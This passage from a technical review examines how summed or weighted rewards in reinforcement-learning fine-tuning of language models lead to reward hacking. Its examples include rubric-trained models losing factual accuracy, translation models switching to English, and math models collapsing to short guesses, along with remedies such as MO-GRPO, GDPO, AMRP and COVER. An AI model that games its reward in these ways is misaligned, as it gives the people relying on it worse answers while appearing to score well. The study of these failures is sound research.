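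Language models don't always face such a fixed budget, since training can improve several qualities at once. Under the pressure formula, an omitted quality changes by √2 · d times its correlation with the sum, so an added reward can help or harm it. Suppose factual accuracy is not in the sum and has a correlation of −0.3 with a reward for completeness. The table shows how accuracy changes at 4 nats when a developer adds a second reward that has equal weight and variance and is uncorrelated with the first:

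| Second reward's correlation with accuracy | Change in accuracy, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| No second reward | −0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.60 |
| −0.3 | −1.20 |

When the first reward is negatively correlated with accuracy, adding a second reward unrelated to accuracy slows accuracy's decline, because the second reward takes some of the optimization pressure. Adding one that is also negatively correlated with accuracy speeds up the decline. In this setting, a sum of rewards can therefore lower a quality it omits faster than either reward would alone, even at equal KL divergence.

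*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that image models trained on GenEval, an automatic check that a picture contains the requested objects, tended to omit or simplify backgrounds. Adding a learned human-preference reward restored richer scenes and kept the requested objects. The preference reward evidently measured much of what GenEval missed.

Having many rewards doesn't guarantee such coverage. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on rubrics. Each prompt's rubric is a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets, so it is a sum of many small components. The rubrics they analyzed had about 26 criteria per prompt.

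In one experiment, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a strong model to check its responses against a rubric. Judges who applied the rubric preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same kinds of judges preferred the starting model's responses on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

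A possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was on criteria that require correctness or the absence of something undesirable. Longer answers could meet more of the first kind while adding errors that few criteria would catch. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the weights or adding criteria, and they trained only one model in each setting.

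Inaccurate checking caused a separate problem. When a weaker model checked the medical criteria, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected a growing share of the newly credited criteria, from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger checker, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. Better checking also more than halved the fall in overall quality, but did not prevent it.

### Changing the components during training

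A limited search found no later study that tracks gold quality while varying the number, weights and correlation of learned rewards. The closest, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), randomly removed some rubric criteria from the reward at each training step. It scored all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO could still compare them.

They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions. A cheap language model scored the criteria during training, and a stronger one supplied the gold score on separate benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model on science questions, the gold score peaked near step 200 whether training used the full rubric or dropped about half the criteria. By step 600, it had fallen by 21.5 points with the full rubric and 16.4 points with dropout. The peak scores were also similar, so dropout reduced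 the decline from continued training without raising the best score much.

Correlation between criteria matters because rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. Three versions of "well organized" act like one criterion with three times the weight. If training drops each criterion independently half the time, it drops all three at only one step in eight. Dropping similar criteria as a group removes the requirement at half the steps, and it improved the gold score further than independent dropout did at the same rate.

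Yang and colleagues also tested giving more weight to the criteria on which responses to the same prompt differ most, but this did worse than keeping the original weights. They never trained on a single criterion, so their results can't show whether the full rubric made the model exploit any one criterion sooner than training on that criterion alone would have.

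## How differences in scale and tails let one reward dominate the sum

The criteria in a rubric share a pass-or-fail scale, but most sums mix rewards with different scales. A learned reward may vary by several points among responses to the same prompt, while a format check varies by at most one. The reward that varies more has more influence on training, even when the weights are equal.

### Effective weights

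If two uncorrelated rewards have weights of 1 and standard deviations of 3 and 1, their sum has a variance of 9 + 1 = 10 and a standard deviation of about 3.16. By the pressure formula, each reward receives a fraction of its solo pressure at a given KL divergence, equal to its correlation with the sum. This fraction is 3/3.16, or 95%, for the first reward and 1/3.16, or 32%, for the second.

If each reward reaches its proxy point at 4 nats when optimized alone, then when the sum is optimized, the first reaches it at 4.4 nats and the second at 40 nats.

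A reward's effective weight in the sum is its nominal weight times its standard deviation. If two rewards have equal nominal weights but the first has three times the standard deviation of the second, the result is the same as giving them weights of 3 and 1 on equal scales. Nominal weights of 1/3 and 1 would equalize the optimization pressure on the two rewards.

Unequal scales, like unequal weights, can make one reward fall. With effective weights of 3 and 1, the second reward falls whenever its correlation with the first is below −1/3.

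A reward's effective weight depends on its standard deviation across the current model's responses to the same prompt, so effective weights change during training. A pass/fail check has a standard deviation of 0.5 when half the responses pass, but only 0.14 when 98% do.

### Why GRPO does not correct for scale

GRPO divides by a standard deviation, so it might seem to solve the problem. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that it doesn't. Subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation don't change correlations, so in a large group the advantage A has the same correlation with reward j as the sum R does. If σ_j and σ are the standard deviations of r_j and R, that correlation is

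corr(r_j, A) = Cov(r_j, R)/(σ_j σ) = (σ_j² + covariances of r_j with the other rewards)/(σ_j σ).

If the rewards are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to σ_j/σ, and the advantage mostly follows the reward with the highest variance.

MO-GRPO, the remedy that Ichihara and colleagues propose, standardizes each reward within the group before adding:

Aᵢ = Σ_j (r_j,i − mean of r_j)/(standard deviation of r_j).

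With K uncorrelated rewards, each then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, so each reward in the example above would receive 71% of the pressure it would receive alone. Changing a reward's units or zero point no longer has an effect.

Even after standardization, the pressure on each reward can be unequal when there are more than two rewards and some are correlated. Suppose two of three rewards have a correlation of 0.8 and the third is uncorrelated with both. Each of the first two receives 84% of the pressure it would receive if optimized alone, while the third receives 47%.

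### Tests of MO-GRPO

Ichihara and colleagues first tested GRPO and MO-GRPO on a bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among 50 options and learns from the rewards. Three rewards depended on the same hidden value of each option, with added noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. A tenth of the first reward was subtracted from the second. Over 5,000 steps, GRPO learned the two less variable rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three. Since the three rewards favor the same options on average, GRPO had difficulty because noise in one reward obscured better information in the others, not because the goals conflicted.

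Translation provided a real conflict. The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models to translate English into Japanese or Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The accuracy reward was BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference. GPT-4o-mini then compared the results with the starting model's translations:

| Language and model | BLEURT before training | BLEURT, GRPO | BLEURT, MO-GRPO | Win rate, GRPO | Win rate, MO-GRPO |
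|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Sarashina | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 66.0% | 76.8% |
| Japanese, Qwen | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 53.0% | 88.8% |
| Japanese, Llama | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 35.6% | 68.8% |
| Chinese, Qwen | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 53.9% | 68.1% |
| Chinese, Llama | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 33.2% | 71.7% |

GRPO lowered accuracy in every case and raised readability. For one sentence, the Llama model trained with GRPO produced simplified English instead of Japanese. The English text scored 0.99 on readability and 0.57 on BLEURT, while the MO-GRPO model's Japanese translation scored 0.40 on readability and 0.69 on BLEURT. The English text has the higher total, 1.56 against 1.09, so GRPO was correctly optimizing the sum.

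Across the Llama model's Japanese translations, readability varied roughly three times as much as BLEURT, close to the ratio in the worked example. Across its Chinese translations, readability varied more than ten times as much. GRPO depends on how much each reward varies among translations of the same sentence, which may be different, but the imbalance fits the results. After GRPO training for Chinese, 68.7% of the Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% after MO-GRPO.

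The readability reward was partly at fault because it gave high scores to text in the wrong language. When the researchers added a large penalty for such text, its share fell to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO, and the win rates rose to 71.5% and 74.0%. Fixing the reward removed most of the difference between the methods. With the faulty reward, GRPO gave BLEURT too little influence to offset the error.

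In the Japanese task, fixed means and standard deviations estimated from older data also prevented the decline in accuracy. The benefit therefore came from putting the rewards on reasonable scales, which a developer could do with well-chosen weights.

The last experiment combined a learned reward for following instructions, which tends to favor long answers, with a reward for matching the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised the Llama model's learned reward from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for conflicting rewards, but they did not measure quality separately for this task. Equalizing scales is not always enough, since MO-GRPO collapsed in a later test by other researchers.

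### GDPO

GDPO, from Liu and colleagues, also standardizes each reward within the group. It then multiplies each standardized reward by the developer's weight and adds the results, whereas MO-GRPO weights the rewards equally. Finally, GDPO standardizes the totals across the whole batch of prompts. Without this last step, the standard deviation of the totals would grow with the number of rewards, reaching √K for K uncorrelated rewards. Some training runs that skipped it failed to converge.

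Liu and colleagues argue for standardizing each reward separately because GRPO loses information. Suppose a group has two responses and two pass/fail rewards. GRPO gives the better response the same advantage whether it is ahead on one reward or both, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the lead. GDPO gives it twice the advantage when it is ahead on both.

They trained models to call software tools, using a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the averages over five runs were:

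| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The division doesn't change the relative scales within a group, but it may still explain the 0% through its effect on groups whose responses tie on correctness and differ only in format. In these groups, GRPO's division enlarges the format differences to the usual size of an advantage. Without the division, they stay small, and the larger differences in correctness from other prompts can outweigh them.

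Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, repeated the comparison and found that format compliance started to improve only at step 25 under GRPO, later than under GDPO. Final accuracy differed little. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it was 70.4% for GRPO and 71.9% for GDPO.

GDPO also helped when both rewards were pass/fail checks, one for correct mathematics and one for staying under 4,000 tokens. On problems from the AIME competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was correct 29.4% of the time after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. It also exceeded the length limit less often after GDPO (6.5% against 10.8%). Its accuracy before training was 29.8%, so GDPO kept accuracy on these problems about the same.

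### What normalization can get wrong

Standardizing every reward separately discards scale differences that a developer may have intended. It also cancels any weight applied beforehand. Montero and colleagues trained models on medical rubrics with 5 to 17 criteria per prompt, where an essential criterion had a weight of 1 and an optional one 0.3. Multiplying a pass/fail score by 0.3 also multiplies its standard deviation by 0.3, so under GDPO the two criteria had the same influence. In single runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, the final score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, was 0.026 when GDPO applied the weights before standardization and 0.213 when it applied them afterward.

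Rare failures also receive very large negative advantages. Suppose 15 of 16 responses pass a format check and half are correct. The failing response gets −3.87 for format, while correctness adds or subtracts only 1. If that response is correct, its total is −2.87. A wrong answer in the right format gets −0.74, even though the two would tie on raw scores.

For a learned reward, the differences that standardization enlarges may be meaningless. If the scores in a group differ only in the third decimal place, standardization gives them the same influence as a reward that clearly separates good responses from bad. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the noise in GRPO's updates has a lower bound inversely proportional to the reward's variance on the prompt. Dividing the standard deviation by 10 therefore multiplies this bound by 100.

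*CorrGRPO* (2026) notes that an exactly constant reward contributes nothing. For nearly constant rewards, *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) relies on a small constant that GDPO adds to the standard deviation before dividing. This gives only slight protection, because with the value of 0.0001 in Ichihara and colleagues' code, a reward with a standard deviation of 0.001 keeps 91% of its full influence.

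GDPO also doesn't account for how reliable each reward is. Montero and colleagues reversed the verdicts on one rubric criterion at random half the time, which made it pure noise, and GDPO still gave it an equal share of the total. The noise had no detectable effect on HealthBench scores, perhaps because the other criteria still carried information.

Giving many rewards equal shares can dilute the main goal. With five uncorrelated rewards, correctness receives 45% of the pressure it would get as the only reward. Verma tried GDPO with five rewards for the search agent and attributed the failed run to this kind of dilution. Three modified versions did no better, although one ran out of memory, so the method may not be the only cause of the failures.

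### Heavy-tailed errors

Two rewards with equal standard deviations can differ greatly in how often they produce extreme scores. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Normal distributions are light-tailed, while distributions with power-law tails, such as P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, are heavy-tailed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if a reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, some model has an average reward as high as you like at a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. To construct one, choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of a reward above t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the average reward, because a probability of c/t multiplies rewards of at least t. The KL divergence is roughly

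(c/t) · log[(c/t)/P(X > t)].

For a heavy-tailed reward, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t increases. With the power law above and c = 5:

| Threshold t | Original probability of exceeding t | New probability | KL divergence | Rise in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 5% | 0.49 nats | 7.4 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.5% | 0.07 nats | 7.5 |
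| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.0005% | 0.00014 nats | 7.5 |

A rise of 7.5 is 8.7 standard deviations. With normally distributed scores, 0.07 nats would allow a rise of at most 0.38.

Suppose the reward is true quality plus an error, and only the error has a heavy tail. At a KL divergence near zero, average quality can hardly change, so almost all of the gain in reward is error. The reward is enormous but the responses are no better than the starting model's, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. If the error and the quality are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty instead raises average quality without limit.

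The theorem proves that such models exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it's more likely that both reward and KL divergence would grow. Rewards with an upper limit, such as pass/fail checks, avoid the problem.

Gui and colleagues derive the limit that true quality approaches under best-of-n as n grows, assuming that quality is bounded and independent of the error. With normal errors, quality approaches its maximum. With exponential-tailed errors, it levels off below the maximum, and with heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the starting average. The return can be slow. In their simulations with Student's t distributions, which have heavier tails when the degrees of freedom are lower, quality had clearly declined by n = 512 with 6 degrees of freedom or fewer, but was still rising with 30.

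### Extreme totals usually come from one component

Averaging independent normal errors works because a large average requires several errors to be large together. Heavy-tailed errors behave differently. *Large deviations for sums of multivariate stretched-exponential random variables* (2026) cites a proof that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions and large t,

P(X₁ + … + X_J > t) ≈ J · P(X₁ > t).

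The right side is also approximately the probability that at least one variable exceeds t. An extreme total therefore usually comes from one extreme component. *Large Deviations Of Sums Mainly Due To Just One Summand* (Pinelis, 2021) shows that, for very heavy power-law tails, the other components together are then probably negligible. *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations* (2009) explains that with light tails, no single variable becomes excessively large compared with the rest.

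Averaging an ensemble protects less against large errors when the errors have heavy tails. The average of J errors exceeds t when their sum exceeds Jt. If P(X > x) = 1/x³, the formula gives this a probability of about J/(Jt)³, which is 1/J² times the probability for a single model. If one model's error exceeds some size once in a million responses, the average error of five independent models exceeds it about once in 25 million responses with these power-law tails, and about once in 10²⁶ with normal errors.

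For best-of-n, averaging five models lets a developer draw about 25 times as many candidates before meeting an error of a given large size, so a safe limit of 1,000 candidates would become 25,000. With normal errors, the developer could raise the limit to the fifth power, which would be 10¹⁵ candidates. These figures assume that the models share no errors.

The reward with the heaviest tail can dominate a sum's extreme values even if it has the smallest effective weight. Suppose that, of the earlier rewards with standard deviations of 3 and 1, the first is normal and the second follows the power law, shifted and rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first accounts for 90% of the sum's variance, but it exceeds its mean by 15 points only once in 3.5 million responses, while the second does so once in 3,000. Mild optimization of the sum mostly raises the first reward, and strong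 optimization increasingly selects responses with extreme scores on the second.

In GRPO, a single extreme score also reduces the effect of the other rewards. If one of 16 responses scores 100 points above the rest on a learned reward, the standard deviation of the totals is about 24, and dividing by it shrinks the difference between a correct and an incorrect answer from 1 to 0.04. Standardizing each reward separately confines this shrinkage to the learned reward. If half the answers are correct, the difference between a correct and an incorrect answer is then 2, regardless of the extreme score.

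### The tails of real reward models

The available measurements suggest that learned rewards usually have light tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and found that the scores were approximately normally distributed. A smaller reward model gave a similar result on random text. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous.

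Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for text that Starling would score too highly. The best text they found scored only about 2 points above average and was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats. That is far too much divergence for catastrophic Goodhart, although a stronger search might find a worse example.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. They therefore created heavy tails by raising the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and a KL penalty, and measured quality with a stronger reward model. With the altered scores, quality rose and then collapsed. Replacing the KL penalty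 with one based on Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability more heavily, prevented the collapse.

Raising a reward's scores to a power leaves their ranking unchanged, so best-of-n on that reward alone would choose the same responses. In a weighted sum, the same change could alter which response has the highest total. A developer who combines rewards therefore has to check the shape of each reward's distribution as well as its ranking accuracy.

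Light tails don't rule out overoptimization. Gao and colleagues observed it in ordinary reward models, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence between error and quality caused it. Detecting such dependence requires more than the scores. In Gui and colleagues' tests, six of 13 reward models gave their highest scores to programs that were correct less often than average. The spread of the top scores was worse than chance at predicting where limiting n would help, while the share of correct answers among the top-scoring responses predicted it almost perfectly.

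## How an easy reward displaces a harder one

Putting rewards on the same scale doesn't make them equally easy to earn. A model can learn to write shorter answers within a few steps, but learning to solve harder problems takes much longer. Three studies from 2026 used rewards that all run from 0 to 1 and examined what happens when one is easier to earn than another.

Each study has its own name for the problem. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) call it aggregation-induced reward hacking in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. Li and colleagues call it multi-reward hacking, and count it only when the model that maximizes the combined reward scores lower on the true reward than some alternative. Lu and Jiang call it cross-objective interference. They count any run in which one reward rises while another falls from its peak by more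 than noise and more than 15% of its range, so their count includes milder cases.

### Why the easier reward wins

Li and colleagues analyze a single prompt with two rewards, a main one and an easy one. The model can give three kinds of response. A null response earns nothing. A shortcut always earns the easy reward, and also earns the main reward with probability η. An honest attempt earns both rewards with probability η. If it doesn't earn both, it earns the main reward alone with probability ρ, and otherwise earns nothing. η measures how compatible the rewards are, and ρ measures how reliably an attempt succeeds.

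With a weight of 1 on each reward, the average totals are

shortcut: 1 + η

attempt: 2η + (1 − η)ρ.

The shortcut earns (1 − η)(1 − ρ) more than attempts do, which is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the shortcut's total is 1.10 and the total for attempts is 1.01. Attempts earn less because they sometimes fail and earn nothing, while the shortcut always earns something.

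Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then converges to the shortcut from any starting point, even if the model begins with far more attempts than shortcuts. The theorem covers every symmetric rule, meaning one that gives the same total when the two rewards swap values, under two conditions. Earning one reward must give a higher total than earning none, and earning more must never lower the total. The proof models the average update, without sampling noise.

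In the numerical example, with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the starting model gives null responses half the time, attempts 45% of the time and shortcuts 5% of the time. Attempts become more common at first because they earn more reward than null responses. Then shortcuts slowly replace them and make up 99% of responses after about 10,000 updates. If the true reward puts a weight of 0.9 on the main reward and 0.1 on the easy one, the model ends with a true reward of 0.19, compared with 0.83 for a model that always makes attempts.

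The shortcut maximizes the equally weighted sum, so the optimizer is working correctly. The loss in true reward comes from training with equal weights when the true weights are 0.9 and 0.1. In this example, making the main weight 14% larger than the easy one is enough to bring the true reward close to 0.83. When attempts succeed less often, the main weight must be larger, about 3.9 times the easy one at ρ = 0.3.

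### Collapse in training runs

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps, with responses limited to 512 tokens and no KL penalty. The easy reward was either brevity (under 200 tokens) or a negative final answer. The second imitates a flawed grader, since only about 5% of the problems have negative answers. The table shows pass@4, the share of held-out problems for which at least one of four responses is correct:

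| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answer, 1.7B | Negative answer, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Minimum of the two rewards | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
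| Gate | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

With equal weights and the brevity reward, the average response shrank to 9 tokens, just enough for a guess in the required answer format. The larger model's guesses still scored higher than its responses before training, but those earlier responses averaged 497 tokens and many hit the token limit, which probably lowered the starting score.

MO-GRPO, which standardizes each reward separately, did no better than the plain sum. Both rewards were already on the same scale, so correcting for scale could not help.

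Yuan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the unweighted sum of three rewards for mathematics: a correct answer, a required format, and a length reward that starts to fall only above 2,800 tokens. Between steps 35 and 40, accuracy collapsed from 0.258 to 0.090, while the average sum rose from 1.445 to 1.973. The format and length rewards together therefore rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. Responses became much shorter than the length reward required, probably because a short response is sure to finish in the right format before it runs out of tokens.

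Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with one reward, so a fall in accuracy when training on a sum of rewards isn't necessarily caused by the summing. To isolate the effect of summing, Lu and Jiang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each of three rewards alone and on their sum. The rewards were accuracy, clarity (a marked final answer and visible steps) and conciseness (a response shorter than the average training response so far).

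| Training reward | Final accuracy | Fall from peak accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 0.535 | 0.059 | 505 |
| Clarity alone | 0.134 | 0.349 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness alone | 0.000 | 0.153 | 2 |
| Equally weighted sum | 0.359 | 0.141 | 113 |

Most of the fall under the sum therefore came from combining the rewards. But the sum did not push the easy reward further than training on that reward alone, which reduced responses to 2 tokens. The sum did limit the gain in accuracy, which ended well above its starting value of 0.020 but far below the level reached by training on accuracy alone.

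### Why a small weight may not be enough

With GRPO, giving an easy reward such as brevity a small weight may not keep it from displacing correctness on hard prompts. When no response in the group is correct, GRPO trains on brevity alone, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the small weight. Suppose all eight responses in a group are wrong and two of them are short. If brevity has a weight of 0.1, the short responses score 0.1 and the others score 0, so the short ones get an advantage of +1.73. They would get the same advantage with a weight of 0.001.

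Such groups are common early in training. If each response has a 5% chance of being correct, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no correct response. Li and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model started at about this level of accuracy.

They calculated how large the easy reward's weight can be, relative to the main one, before training converges to the shortcut. These figures are for η = 0, where no response earns both rewards:

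| Success rate ρ of attempts | Without dividing by the standard deviation | GRPO, starting mostly with attempts | GRPO, starting mostly with shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none found |

Compared with training without the division, GRPO tolerates a larger weight on easy prompts but a smaller one on hard prompts, where even a relative weight of 0.001 led to the shortcut for the last entry. Real training data mixes easy and hard prompts, so a weight that is safe for one prompt can lead to the shortcut on another.

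In the training runs, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 prevented collapse in only one of the four settings, the 4-billion-parameter model with the negative-answer reward. The smaller model collapsed with the same weights and reward. Li and colleagues tried five weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model, and nearly all of its answers ended up negative in every case, though this took longer with smaller weights.

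Yuan and colleagues doubled the weight on accuracy relative to each of the other two rewards. After training, the model averaged 45.9% accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.5% when trained with equal weights and 55.9% before training.

If GRPO's division is part of the problem, other algorithms should be less affected. With equal weights, Yuan and colleagues found an accuracy of 54.3% for PPO, 52.5% for GDPO and 37.5% for GRPO. The PPO result fits this explanation, because PPO does not standardize rewards within a group. But PPO also differs from GRPO in other ways, and each figure comes from a single run.

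Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that omits the division, is a more direct test. It collapsed in all four of Li and colleagues' settings, but they used it only with equal weights, where their theorem predicts collapse with or without the division. Combining Dr.GRPO with a small weight is a possible remedy that would be easy to test.

A KL penalty did not help at the two strengths Li and colleagues tried. With a coefficient of 0.01, the sum still collapsed, and with a coefficient of 1, the models hardly learned anything. Li and colleagues did not test values in between, where a useful setting could lie.

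### Why a collapse can persist

Removing the easy reward after a collapse may not undo the damage. For comparison, Li and colleagues adapted Moskovitz and colleagues' constrained training, with correctness as the main objective and a requirement that at least half the responses be short. Once more than half were short, the weight on brevity fell to zero within about 20 steps, and the model then trained on correctness alone. It still ended with 9-token responses and a pass@4 of 0.222 for the larger model, no better than the plain sum.

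Yuan and colleagues call this shortcut lock-in. When nearly every sampled response is a short guess, few groups contain a worked solution for GRPO to reinforce. Exact optimization would avoid this problem because it adjusts the probability of every possible response, including those a training run would almost never sample. The order in which a developer applies the rewards can therefore determine the outcome of a real run.

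Lock-in also limits how much an early warning can help. Li and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on the sum of correctness and the negative-answer reward. For most of the run, its accuracy matched that of a model trained on correctness alone. It then fell to 0.044, compared with 0.708 for correctness alone. A developer who checked accuracy halfway through would have seen nothing wrong, and recovering at the end would have required an earlier checkpoint.

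### Weights that adapt to each reward's progress

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training. For each reward i, it tracks a running average μᵢ, a running standard deviation σᵢ and the latest change in the average, Δᵢ. It then multiplies three factors:

shortfall: softplus(k_s(μ̄ − μᵢ))

volatility: 1 + λσᵢ/μᵢ

progress: softplus(−k_pΔᵢ)

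Here μ̄ is the average of all the μᵢ, and softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ), a smooth version of max(x, 0). The constants k_s, λ and k_p set the strength of each factor. The method then rescales the products so that the weights average 1. Rewards that are low, variable or no longer improving get more weight.

Suppose accuracy averages 0.2 while format and length both average 0.95, all three rewards are pass/fail, and their averages are steady. With the settings used for mathematics (k_s = 5 and λ = 1), accuracy gets a shortfall factor of 2.58 and a volatility factor of 3. Format and length each get a shortfall factor of 0.25 and a volatility factor of 1.23. The final weights are about 2.78 for accuracy and 0.11 each for format and length.

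Yuan and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, on questions that the model answers with citations to retrieved passages, and on general requests scored by a learned reward model. The scores are out of 100:

| Task and model | Score | Before training | Equal weights | AMRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | 55.92 | 37.53 | 60.72 |
| Mathematics, DeepSeek-Math 7B | Accuracy | 8.49 | 15.87 | 18.60 |
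| Cited answers, Qwen3 4B | Correctness | 37.14 | 38.38 | 43.70 |
| Cited answers, Llama 3.1 8B | Correctness | 33.74 | 37.42 | 65.72 |
| General requests, Qwen3 4B | Average of three learned rewards | 57.91 | 78.92 | 79.50 |
| General requests, Llama 3.1 8B | Average of three learned rewards | 77.75 | 81.01 | 81.55 |

On the citation task, the easier reward was for citing passages that support the text. In one example, the retrieved passages contained the answer, "Rob Davies". The model cited the right document and wrote a fluent description of South Africa's Department of Trade and Industry, but never gave the name. On one of the two question sets, equal weights raised the Llama model's citation score from 38.9 to 71.7 but lowered its correctness from 21.7 to 14.8. AMRP raised the citation score to 77.0 and correctness to 65.3, so improving citations did not require lowering correctness.

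In mathematics, AMRP raised the Qwen3 model's accuracy but lowered its average format score from 94.4 with equal weights to 70.2, and its length score by a similar amount. The plain average of the three rewards also fell, from 75.4 to 66.8. AMRP is therefore better only for a developer who values accuracy more than format and length.

In mathematics, the advantage over equal weights is large enough to hold when the settings change. Yuan and colleagues tried 12 combinations of settings, which gave accuracies between 54.5% and 60.7%. The default did best, but two combinations ended below the untrained model, so the improvement over no training is less certain. The contribution of each factor is also uncertain. Removing the progress factor lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, yet that factor reduces the weight of a reward that rises by 0.01 at each step by only about 4%. Each result comes from a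 single run, so much of the 3.6-point drop could be noise.

AMRP is more fundamentally limited as a defense against overoptimization because it gives more weight to any low reward, even one that is faulty or impossible to earn. It also never measures a gold reward, so it can't detect when a component has passed its proxy point.

### Weights that respond to covariance

Lu and Jiang tested nine existing methods for combining rewards, and a new one of their own, on three small models using the accuracy, clarity and conciseness rewards. Five of the existing methods combine the rewards themselves, using fixed weights, weights that change during training or nonlinear formulas. The other four compute a separate gradient for each reward (the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise that reward) and then combine the gradients.

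Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs that used a simpler algorithm than GRPO, without clipping, and accuracy was always the reward that fell. With GRPO, interference occurred in 21 of 30 runs. The gradients of different rewards seldom pointed in opposing directions, even in runs where accuracy declined, which may explain why methods designed to resolve conflicts between gradients did little to prevent interference.

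Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, builds on the local covariance law, by which a small update raises a reward if that reward has a positive covariance with the sum. COVER keeps a running average cₘ of the covariance between each reward and the weight that the training update gives to each response. Whenever cₘ is below a target, it raises that reward's weight:

new wₘ = old wₘ · exp(η_w · max(target − cₘ, 0)),

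where η_w controls the speed of adjustment. The weights never go down, although a reward's share of the total can fall as others rise. If every covariance stays above its target, COVER is the same as a sum with fixed weights.

With the best target, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model finished with an accuracy of 0.435 instead of 0.358, and its accuracy fell 0.101 from its peak instead of 0.149. Accuracy's share of the total weight rose from 33% to 74%. Conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859, and responses grew from 116 to 189 tokens. Final accuracy was still well below the 0.535 reached by training on accuracy alone.

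In these runs, COVER worked more like a schedule than a controller. Accuracy's covariance normally lay between 0.05 and 0.16, and targets within this range made no clear difference. The successful target, 0.40, was so high that the covariance never reached it, so the accuracy weight rose at every step. Raising the weight on a fixed timetable might give a similar result, but Lu and Jiang did not test this. They did test fixed weights on an instruction-following task, setting each to its average under COVER. The instruction-following score was 0.676, compared with 0.714 under COVER. The difference is about twice the standard deviation between runs, which suggests that the timing of the changes matters as well as the average weights, but each score comes from only three runs.

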